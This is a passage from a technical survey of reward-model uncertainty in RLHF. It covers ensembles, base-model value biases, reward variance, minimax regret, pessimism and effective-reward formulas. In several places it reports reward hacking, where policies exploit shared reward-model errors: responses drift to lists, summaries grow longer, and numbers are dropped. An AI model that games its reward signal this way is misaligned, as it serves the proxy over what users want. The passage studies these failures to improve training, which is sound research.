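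When choosing the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected one that beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. With the mean of five models, the win rate was 87.3% if they shared a pretraining seed and 90.0% if they did not. For the best of 32 assistant responses, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The aggregation rule made less difference. With different pretraining seeds, the win rate for Reddit summaries ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. The more cautious rules were slightly better than the mean only for some smaller models.

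In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the damage from a weak KL penalty but did not always prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.05 to 0.025 in experiments with the smallest reward models on the assistant task. The average score given by the judge fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained with a single reward model. It fell from 1.75 to 1.22 for policies trained with the mean score of five reward models from different pretraining seeds.

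The judge may also have rated the models too highly, because it was trained on the same comparisons as they were. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, to compare responses. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, but PaLM 2's comparisons showed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

In some cases, every reward model in an ensemble made the same error. On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chance of errors but made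 the summaries less informative.

An ensemble cannot correct such errors because it detects uncertainty only where its members disagree. Suppose training broke the tie in the same way for all five reward models, so that each scored response C at 3 when its true reward was −2. The mean, median and minimum would all be 3, and the standard deviation would be zero. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the reward, although disagreement is good evidence that they don't.

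*RewardUQ* (2026) studies ensembles on larger models, though not with this design. It compares ensembles and other ways of estimating uncertainty on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but tests the methods that need more compute only up to 4 billion. No method was consistently best, and model size and starting weights mattered most. Ensembles of small output layers on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. The members of these ensembles all share one pretrained network, so the comparison doesn't show whether different pretraining seeds would help as much at 32 billion parameters as they did at 3 billion. *RewardUQ* also includes no reinforcement learning.

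### Values inherited from the base model

The five T5 models had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same text. Developers usually choose between base models that differ in both. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half about the worst.

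The words came from lists that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations.

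The models differed in degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In earlier work, the same group had found a sharper contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

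Christian and colleagues traced this contrast to the language models themselves. They adapted the implicit reward from DPO, treating Llama as if it had been fine-tuned from Gemma, so a word has a positive score if it is more likely under Llama. They weighted each score by the word's average probability under the two models to keep words that are unlikely under both from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

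They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The first dataset contained about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 or so steps, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at about 9,600 steps.

The comparisons carried some information about these words, because training moved the two models towards each other. Between the first and last saved versions, the Gemma-based model raised its ranking of "choice" and lowered that of "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". But the comparisons did not completely determine the scores, which still depended partly on the base model.

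To find out how much data would close the gap, Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The gap shrank with more data and largely disappeared at about 100,000 comparisons. Every run passed through its data twice, so the larger datasets also meant more training steps. However, the plateau in the first experiment suggests that extra steps alone would not have closed the gap.

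The figure of 100,000 is specific to this pair of base models and these two values. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

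Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a wrong answer, so these results do not show that one base model has better values. One-word answers are unlike most of what reward models score, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier tests with longer answers that gave similar results. Christian and colleagues measured scores but did not train policies on them. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model on the same base model, though, a bias in that base model can enter the KL-penalised policy twice, through the reference probabilities and through the reward.

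Base models also affect the accuracy of much larger reward models. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several base models. Those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This shows that preference training does not erase the base model's influence at that scale, although the reward models compared were not equally accurate.

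The benchmark also includes questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these questions, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the scores of correct answers must differ less from one another than from the scores of incorrect ones. A model could pass an ordinary accuracy test while scoring "red" far above "green", and a policy trained on it would then output "red" almost every time.

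### Accurate rewards that are slow to learn from

Even reward models that rank every response correctly can lead to different policies, because accuracy ignores the sizes of the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how these gaps affect policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Such methods raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of those that score below it. If each response has its own logit, the logit of response y changes at the rate

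π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π).

The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy still equals the reference policy.

In the running example, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −2. One reward model scores them at 0.01, 0 and −0.02, which is the correct order. Another scores them at 1, −1 and 0, which wrongly puts C above B. Starting from the reference policy, the expected true reward initially rises more than a hundred times as fast with the second model as with the first, and slightly faster than with the true rewards. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would fix the slow increase here. Rescaling helps less if the large gaps involve only responses that the policy rarely gives, because the scores of its usual responses then remain close together.

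Razin and colleagues measure this closeness by reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy generates. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the constant depends on the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the learned reward and the true reward. A low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly either. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so a high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

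A second theorem covers policies with a separate logit for each response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one excellent response much higher than all the others. It can rank all pairs of the other responses backwards, which would make it right about only 0.2% of pairs if there were 1,000 possible responses.

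For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the training pairs. They trained five reward models, each on a different mix of pairs from the policy's own responses and pairs from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true reward while preserving its order. They put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

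| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

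The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and the true reward could fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

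These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. The compressed reward does separate them, but Razin and colleagues built it for that purpose, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

The compressed reward is tied with the true reward only on accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it predicts win rates closer to 50%, so enough noisy comparisons would distinguish the two. Both rewards have the same best response, so without a KL penalty, the compressed reward delays improvement but does not change which policy is best. The delay matters in practice because developers usually stop training after a few epochs. In best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate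 reward model is always optimal.

### The same reward model with a different policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that suits one policy may be nearly useless for another. Razin and colleagues proved this for policies with separate logits and tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies. Different policies gained the most true reward from different reward models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise accordingly.

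Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some with high scores produced much worse policies if their base model was not from the same line as the policy, even when both descended from the same original Llama model. In best-of-16 sampling, however, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. Malik and colleagues did not establish that low reward variance caused the failures in reinforcement learning.

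*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter reward models trained with different methods, using a larger reward model as the judge. Three of them performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but two led to rapid reward hacking when used to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from Razin's group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which reward model errors cause harm. They prove that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the initial policy produces it much more often than the best response. In one of their simulations, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. With these rewards, the policy first put nearly all its probability on the mediocre response and then stalled. When the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre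 response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one, so training was faster even though the reward model was less accurate.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a measure that ignores a ranking error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since such responses rarely gain probability. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. The policies were no larger than those in the 2025 experiments, so the study broadens the evidence but does not show that the result holds for much larger models.

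Shang and colleagues also prove that reward model errors about sufficiently rare responses have little effect for a limited training time. The policy after such training can therefore differ greatly from the KL-penalised optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives one response half the time and another once in a million, and the reward model wrongly scores the rare one 2 points higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the rare response nearly a thousand times as often as the common one. A training run that samples responses would at first see the rare one only about once in a million samples, and might end before the error had any visible effect.

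## What can be guaranteed under different tie-breaking rules

Comparisons of A with B provide no information about c, so a developer has to choose between A and C without knowing it. Some tie-breaking rules still limit how much reward this choice can lose. The calculations below use the same example, with r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and c between −2 and 3, and leave out the KL penalty so that the policy can choose any response.

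### Choosing between A and C

As in the earlier calculation, always giving A loses at most 2 (when c is 3), and always giving C loses at most 3 (when c is −2). B is never worth giving, because A is better by 1 whatever c is. A developer who optimises an arbitrary member of the feasible set can also lose 3, by picking c = 2 and giving C when the true value is −2.

Mixing the two responses lowers the worst-case regret. If the policy gives C with probability p and A otherwise, its regret is 2(1 − p) when c = 3 and 3p when c = −2. Values of c between these limits give smaller regret. At p = 0.4, both regrets are 1.2. A larger p would increase the regret at c = −2 and a smaller p would increase it at c = 3, so p = 0.4 is the minimax regret policy.

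A developer could instead draw c uniformly between −2 and 3 and act as if the drawn value were true. Two fifths of that range lies above 1, so this rule also gives C with probability 0.4. But a developer who makes the draw once, for instance by training a single reward model with a random seed, gets a policy that always gives A or always gives C. The limit of 1.2 then holds only on average over possible training runs, and a single run can lose 2 or 3.

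The two rules agree here because only one response is unseen. Suppose there is another unseen response, D, whose reward also lies between −2 and 3. The minimax regret policy then always gives A and loses at most 2, because any probability given to C would increase the loss if D's reward is high and C's is low, and vice versa. Drawing rewards for C and D independently and uniformly from that range would lead to A only 36% of the time, and the resulting policy could lose 2.32.

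The minimax policy protects against the worst case but does worse on average if c is uniformly distributed. The mean of c is then 0.5, so response A has the highest average reward. Always giving A has an expected regret of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the minimax policy or the random draw.

The results also depend on the assumed limits on c. If the upper limit were 100, the minimax regret policy would give C about 97% of the time. The average-reward rule would also choose C, because the mean of c would be 49. Both rules would favour a response that nobody had judged, only because the developer could not rule out a very large reward for it.

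The true reward function is in the feasible set, so at least one member of the set always leads to zero regret. A proof that some reward function in the set produces a good policy therefore guarantees nothing about the reward function that training selects.

### Worst-case reward needs a baseline

Pessimism scores a policy by the least favourable reward function in the feasible set. With r(B) fixed at 0, A always earns 1 and C might earn −2, so A is the pessimistic choice. But fixing r(B) is only a convention, and we can fix r(C) at 0 instead without changing the data or the assumptions. The same reward functions then have r(A) = 1 − c and r(B) = −c. C always earns 0 and A might earn −2, so the pessimistic choice becomes C.

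Regret avoids this problem because it is the difference between two policies' rewards under the same reward function, so any constant added to the reward cancels. Pessimism needs a similar subtraction, so the developer has to choose a baseline policy and score every other policy by its worst-case advantage over that baseline. Fixing r(B) at 0 amounts to using B as the baseline, and likewise for C.

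The reference policy is another natural baseline, and it earns 0.45 + 0.1c on average. The best pessimistic policy against it gives A 90% of the time and C 10%, which moves all of B's probability to A and leaves C's unchanged. This policy earns 0.9 + 0.1c, which is 0.45 more than the reference policy for every value of c.

| Rule | How often the policy gives C | Largest possible regret | Expected regret if c is uniform |
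|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise an arbitrary member | 0% or 100% | 3 | 0.4 or 0.9 |
| Pessimism, baseline C | 100% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Pessimism, baseline B | 0% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Highest average reward | 0% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Pessimism, baseline reference policy | 10% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Minimax regret, or a uniform draw | 40% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

### A greedy policy that more data does not fix

These calculations take the win rate of A over B as exactly known. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study what a learner can guarantee from n comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, and xᵢ the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. Let Σ be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

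‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ K √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where K is a constant and γ gets smaller as the range of possible rewards gets wider. The norm ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv), so the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. That error shrinks as n grows, but the bound does not limit errors in other gaps. In the earlier linear example, A and B differed only in the first feature, so an error in w₂ has a norm of zero and the bound allows any value of c.

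Zhu and colleagues then construct a case in which the greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest estimated reward, keeps failing. The case has four responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a₂ with a₃ in the other. The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ measure the second weight accurately, but only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives direct evidence about the first weight. Although a₃ is better, a₂ wins that comparison with probability 26.9%, and the estimate of the first weight is then positive if n is large. Both a₁ and a₂ have the first feature, so one of them gets the highest score, and the greedy policy's reward is at least 1 lower than a₄'s.

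More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not correct this error. The expected regret stays near 0.27 for large n, and Zhu and colleagues' theorem guarantees it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Held-out comparisons collected in the same way would almost never reveal the problem, because nearly all would be between a₁ and a₂.

This failure differs slightly from the one involving c. Repeated comparisons of a₂ with a₃ would determine the first weight, so the reward gaps between all four responses are identifiable in principle. But the annotators make only one such comparison, however large the dataset becomes.

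### The pessimistic estimator and its reference vector

Zhu and colleagues propose keeping every weight vector within the error bound of θ̂ and scoring each policy under the least favorable one. For a single prompt, the score of a response with features φ is the smallest value of θ · (φ − v) over these weight vectors, where v is a reference vector that serves as the baseline. This score equals the estimated advantage over the baseline minus a penalty that is larger when the data contain less information about the direction φ − v.

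Suppose v is (0, 0, 0), the features of a₃. Annotators compared a₁ and a₂ n − 1 times, and the features of a₄ equal the difference between the features of those two responses, so the penalty for a₄ shrinks as n grows. The penalties for a₁ and a₂ do not shrink, because both responses depend on the weight that annotators measured only once. With enough data, the pessimistic policy gives a₄ with high probability. With less data, it may give a₃, which loses only 0.1.

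In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖,

apart from a small correction that the method needs when Σ has no inverse. Here π* is the best policy, and the expectation is over prompts. The second factor measures coverage. If it stays bounded, four times as much data halves the bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems with a given level of coverage.

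This coverage factor can be small or huge, depending on the reference vector v. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them measures only the second weight. With v = (0, 0), the value of the first response also depends on the unmeasured first weight, so the coverage factor has no upper limit. With v = (1, 0), the first weight cancels and the factor is at most 1.

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. This works badly in their counterexample, where the most common vector belongs to a₂, which appears in every comparison. The value of a₄ relative to a₂ depends on the poorly measured first weight, so the pessimistic policy prefers a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1, however many times annotators compare those two. The theorem still holds because the coverage factor grows like √n, which cancels the benefit of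 more data.

The root-n guarantee also relies on the reward being linear in known features. For nonlinear reward functions, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. They suggest approximations for neural networks and note that regularisation towards the original policy, such as a KL penalty, can serve a similar purpose.

### What the data must cover

According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), offline reinforcement learning theorists have gradually weakened their coverage assumptions, from requiring that the data cover all policies to requiring that they cover a single good one. Zhu and colleagues' bound needs only the weaker assumption. It also holds if any other policy replaces π*, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. In the three-response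 example, the data cover A but not C. Pessimism with B as the baseline matches A, but the data cannot guarantee that it comes close to C if C is best.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend this approach to general classes of reward functions. Their method keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a baseline. With high probability, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. They therefore recommend using the distribution of one side of the compared pairs as the baseline, so that the policy does no worse than the behaviour in the data. In general, the method is computationally hard to carry out exactly.

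For tasks with several steps, it matters whether the data cover single steps or whole trajectories. Suppose the data contain the target policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps. Each action is then only twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, but the whole trajectory is about a million times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is not enough in general. In some problems with good step coverage, regret stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons annotators make, because they judge only whole trajectories.

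*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this that learning from a fixed set of preferences is strictly harder than from a fixed set of observed step rewards. But the worst case assumes very little about the reward function, and a simpler class of rewards can need much less coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives a guarantee that depends on step coverage of the best policy and on constants that measure how well preferences identify the reward. Zhan and colleagues had left open the possibility of such results under additional assumptions.

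### The least bad choice for a given use

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (ICLR 2026), Lazzati and Metelli treat minimax regret as one case of a general method. They describe each use of a reward function, which they call an application, by the loss L(r, x) from choosing x when the true reward function is r. This loss can be regret if x is a policy, or error if x is a prediction. They then choose the x that minimises the largest value of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

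Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss that anyone can guarantee from the feedback its uninformativeness for that application. In the example, the comparisons have an uninformativeness of 0 for predicting the gap between A and B, 1.2 for choosing a response, and 2.5 for predicting how much better C is than A. The difference between C and A lies between −3 and 2, so the safest prediction is −0.5, which can be off by at most 2.5.

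A developer can compare this number with the loss they are willing to accept. If the number is too high, they need more feedback or stronger assumptions, which may be wrong, because no method can guarantee an acceptable loss from the same feedback and assumptions.

The method can be applied to their three-action example, where one candidate gives the actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. Always taking the first action loses at most Δ. Taking the second action with probability Δ/(1 + Δ), and the first otherwise, reduces the maximum loss slightly, to Δ/(1 + Δ). Lazzati and Metelli instead suggest mixing the two actions equally, which appears to be a slip, because that would lose 0.5 under the first candidate.

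### When the safest reward function does not fit the data

Developers often need to choose a reward function to optimise rather than a policy, and the safest choice can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose one candidate gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Optimising the wrong candidate loses 1. Optimising any reward function that ranks the third action strictly first loses 0.5 under either candidate. Neither candidate nor any weighted average of the two ranks the third action strictly first, so the safest reward function to optimise contradicts the feedback.

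Choosing a policy by optimising a reward function can also weaken the guarantee. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, optimising any reward function with a single best response gives a policy that never mixes A with C. This raises the smallest worst-case regret from 1.2 to 2.

The benefit of a robust choice over an arbitrary one depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance between reward functions, the robust choice can reduce the worst-case error by at most half. If the loss is regret, the robust choice can eliminate the error entirely. For example, suppose the feedback shows only that a certain policy is optimal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits this feedback, because every policy is optimal under it, so a developer who optimises it could get the worst possible policy. Optimising a reward function that makes the known optimal policy the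 only optimal one leads to zero regret.

### Rob-ReL

Finding the minimax choice can be difficult, so Lazzati and Metelli developed the Rob-ReL algorithm for one specific task, estimating the difference in performance between two policies under the unknown reward. The basic version accepts demonstrations by a nearly optimal expert and noiseless comparisons of trajectories or whole policies. It finds the largest and smallest values of this difference that the feasible set allows. Its estimate is the midpoint of these two values, and the uninformativeness is half the distance between them. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

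The guarantee requires at least one reward function that satisfies every constraint with some margin. Then, with high probability, the estimate's error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen tolerance ε, and the reported uninformativeness is accurate to within ε. The required data and computation grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, and with 1/ε.

In a small demonstration, an agent drives for five steps on a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. A simulated person, Alice, values the objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL used six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true gap was 0.39. The feedback allowed any gap from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary member of the feasible set could have been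 wrong by up to 1.64.

The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback did not even determine which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL shows this uncertainty but cannot remove it. The demonstration also used exact policies and dynamics instead of estimates from data. A language model has far too many possible responses for an algorithm that works with a table of states and actions. The next section covers robust training at a practical scale.

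### A distance that bounds regret from both sides

Picking arbitrarily from the feasible set is fairly safe if all its members are close together, but ordinary distance between lists of rewards measures this poorly. Doubling every reward can produce a distant reward function that ranks all policies identically, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

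*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances without these faults. It first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then divides each reward function by its size and measures how far apart the results are. For a single prompt, the first step can be to subtract the average reward of the responses. On the scale from 0 to 1 in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the reward functions with c = 0.9 and c = 1.1 are about 0.09 apart, although their best responses differ. Those with c = −2 and c = 3 are 0.94 apart.

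Let d be the distance between the true and learned reward functions, and let M be the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. If training moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, the true reward falls by at most U·M·d. For some such pair of policies, it falls by at least L·M·d. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the reward functions. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors.

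The bounds cover every policy change that does not lower the learned reward, so they apply even if training stops before reaching an optimum. The true reward is unknown, but the largest distance between two members of the feasible set can replace d in the upper bound.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier distances. Distances were harder to estimate in a simulated task with continuous movement. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. They attribute this error to sampling noise. The estimates still ranked the test functions in the expected order, but estimates this noisy would make a regret bound much too loose.

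The distances also ignore scale, so a reward function and its double are at distance zero even though they lead to different policies under a KL penalty.

### Are worst cases too gloomy?

Training may rarely produce the most harmful value of c. Two recent theorems show that the ordinary maximum likelihood reward can work well without pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a KL-penalised policy cannot move arbitrarily far from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every policy that training could produce. To get within ε of the best penalised reward, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, compared with the standard 1/ε² without the penalty.

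The number of comparisons this guarantee requires also grows with (1/β)e^(2/β). Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies this factor by more than 600 million. This is only an upper bound, and far fewer comparisons may be enough, but the theorem is of little practical use when the penalty is weak.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains an even faster rate by judging the learned reward only on whether it identifies the best response. The expected regret of the top-ranked response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, assuming that every candidate reward function has a single best response, ahead of all others by some fixed margin.

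Both results exclude the problem with c by assumption. Wu and colleagues require the data to cover everything the reference policy might produce, but the data in the example omit C. Kang assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, so annotators would eventually judge C. The required margin also rules out candidates with c close to 1. These theorems are good reasons not to add pessimism when coverage is good and the KL penalty is strong, but they don't bound the loss from responses that nobody has compared.

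The objection is stronger against the assumed limits on c. If a developer had good reason to believe c was at most 1.2, the minimax regret would be only 0.19. The example's result is pessimistic mostly because it allows c to be as high as 3.

However, bad choices can be common even without an adversary, because optimisation favours the response with the highest score. Suppose there are ten unseen responses, and the reward model in effect gives each a random score between −2 and 3. At least one will score above A's 1 in 99.4% of cases, so the policy will almost always give an unseen response. If the true rewards are spread over the same range and unrelated to the scores, that response will have an average true reward of 0.5, half that of A.

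## Acting on a set of reward functions instead of one

A developer who trains a policy on a single reward model settles the value of c before reinforcement learning begins. The developer could instead use the range of possible values during training, so that the width of the range affects how often the policy gives C. This requires a way to turn many possible rewards into one training signal.

### One score from a range of rewards

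A reward model may return a probability distribution over each response's reward, for example because it is an ensemble, but reinforcement learning still needs one number per response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) calls this number the effective reward. The paper derives it from a Bayesian starting point and from a robust one, and the two results have opposite signs.

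The Bayesian derivation treats the KL-penalised policy as a probability update, with the reference policy as the prior. A response with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after a shift that makes the highest possible reward 0. Averaging over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · E[exp(r/β)]. The usual solution is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β), so the two match if the effective reward is

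r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

The effective reward is never below the mean reward. With r(B) = 0, β = 1 and c uniform between −2 and 3, response C gets an effective reward of 1.38, although the mean of c is 0.5. The policy gives C 19% of the time, compared with 9% if it used the mean.

The optimism comes from averaging exponentials of the reward. If a developer instead averages the ordinary training objective over c, the uncertain reward is replaced by its mean, because the objective is linear in the reward. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a bonus or a penalty.

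The robust derivation adds a reason for caution. An imaginary adversary replaces the believed distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). The quantity in braces then equals β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals Q*, so

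r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For C, the average of exp(−c) is (e² − e⁻³)/5 ≈ 1.468, so the effective reward is about −0.38. The adversary lowers the average of c from 0.5 to −1.03 and incurs a penalty of 0.65. The policy now gives C 3.9% of the time.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Developers who combine several reward models usually take the mean score, the minimum score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three approximate the robust formula. Its expansion begins

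r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. When β is very large, only the mean remains. When β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst case, which leaves the minimum. Dropping everything after the second term gives the variance penalty, which is exact if the distribution is Gaussian.

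| β | Effective reward of C | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.5 (the mean) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.85 | −1.58 |
| 0.1 | −1.61 | −9.92 |
| Near 0 | −2 (the minimum) | No lower limit |

The approximation is good for large β, but for β below about 0.42 it gives C a score lower than any value that c can take. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the higher-order terms are hard to estimate from a few models. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

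The formula suggests multiplying the variance by 1/(2β), whereas developers have usually tuned this multiplier by trial and error. That value follows only if the adversary's cost has the same β as the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but say they can differ. If β is shared, lowering it makes the policy optimize reward more aggressively and also makes the scores more pessimistic.

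The formula also has the baseline problem described in the previous section, because it penalises each response separately. If we fix r(C) = 0 instead of r(B) = 0, the effective rewards are −0.38 for A, −1.38 for B and 0 for C. The policy then gives C 19% of the time, exactly as often as under the optimistic formula with r(B) = 0.

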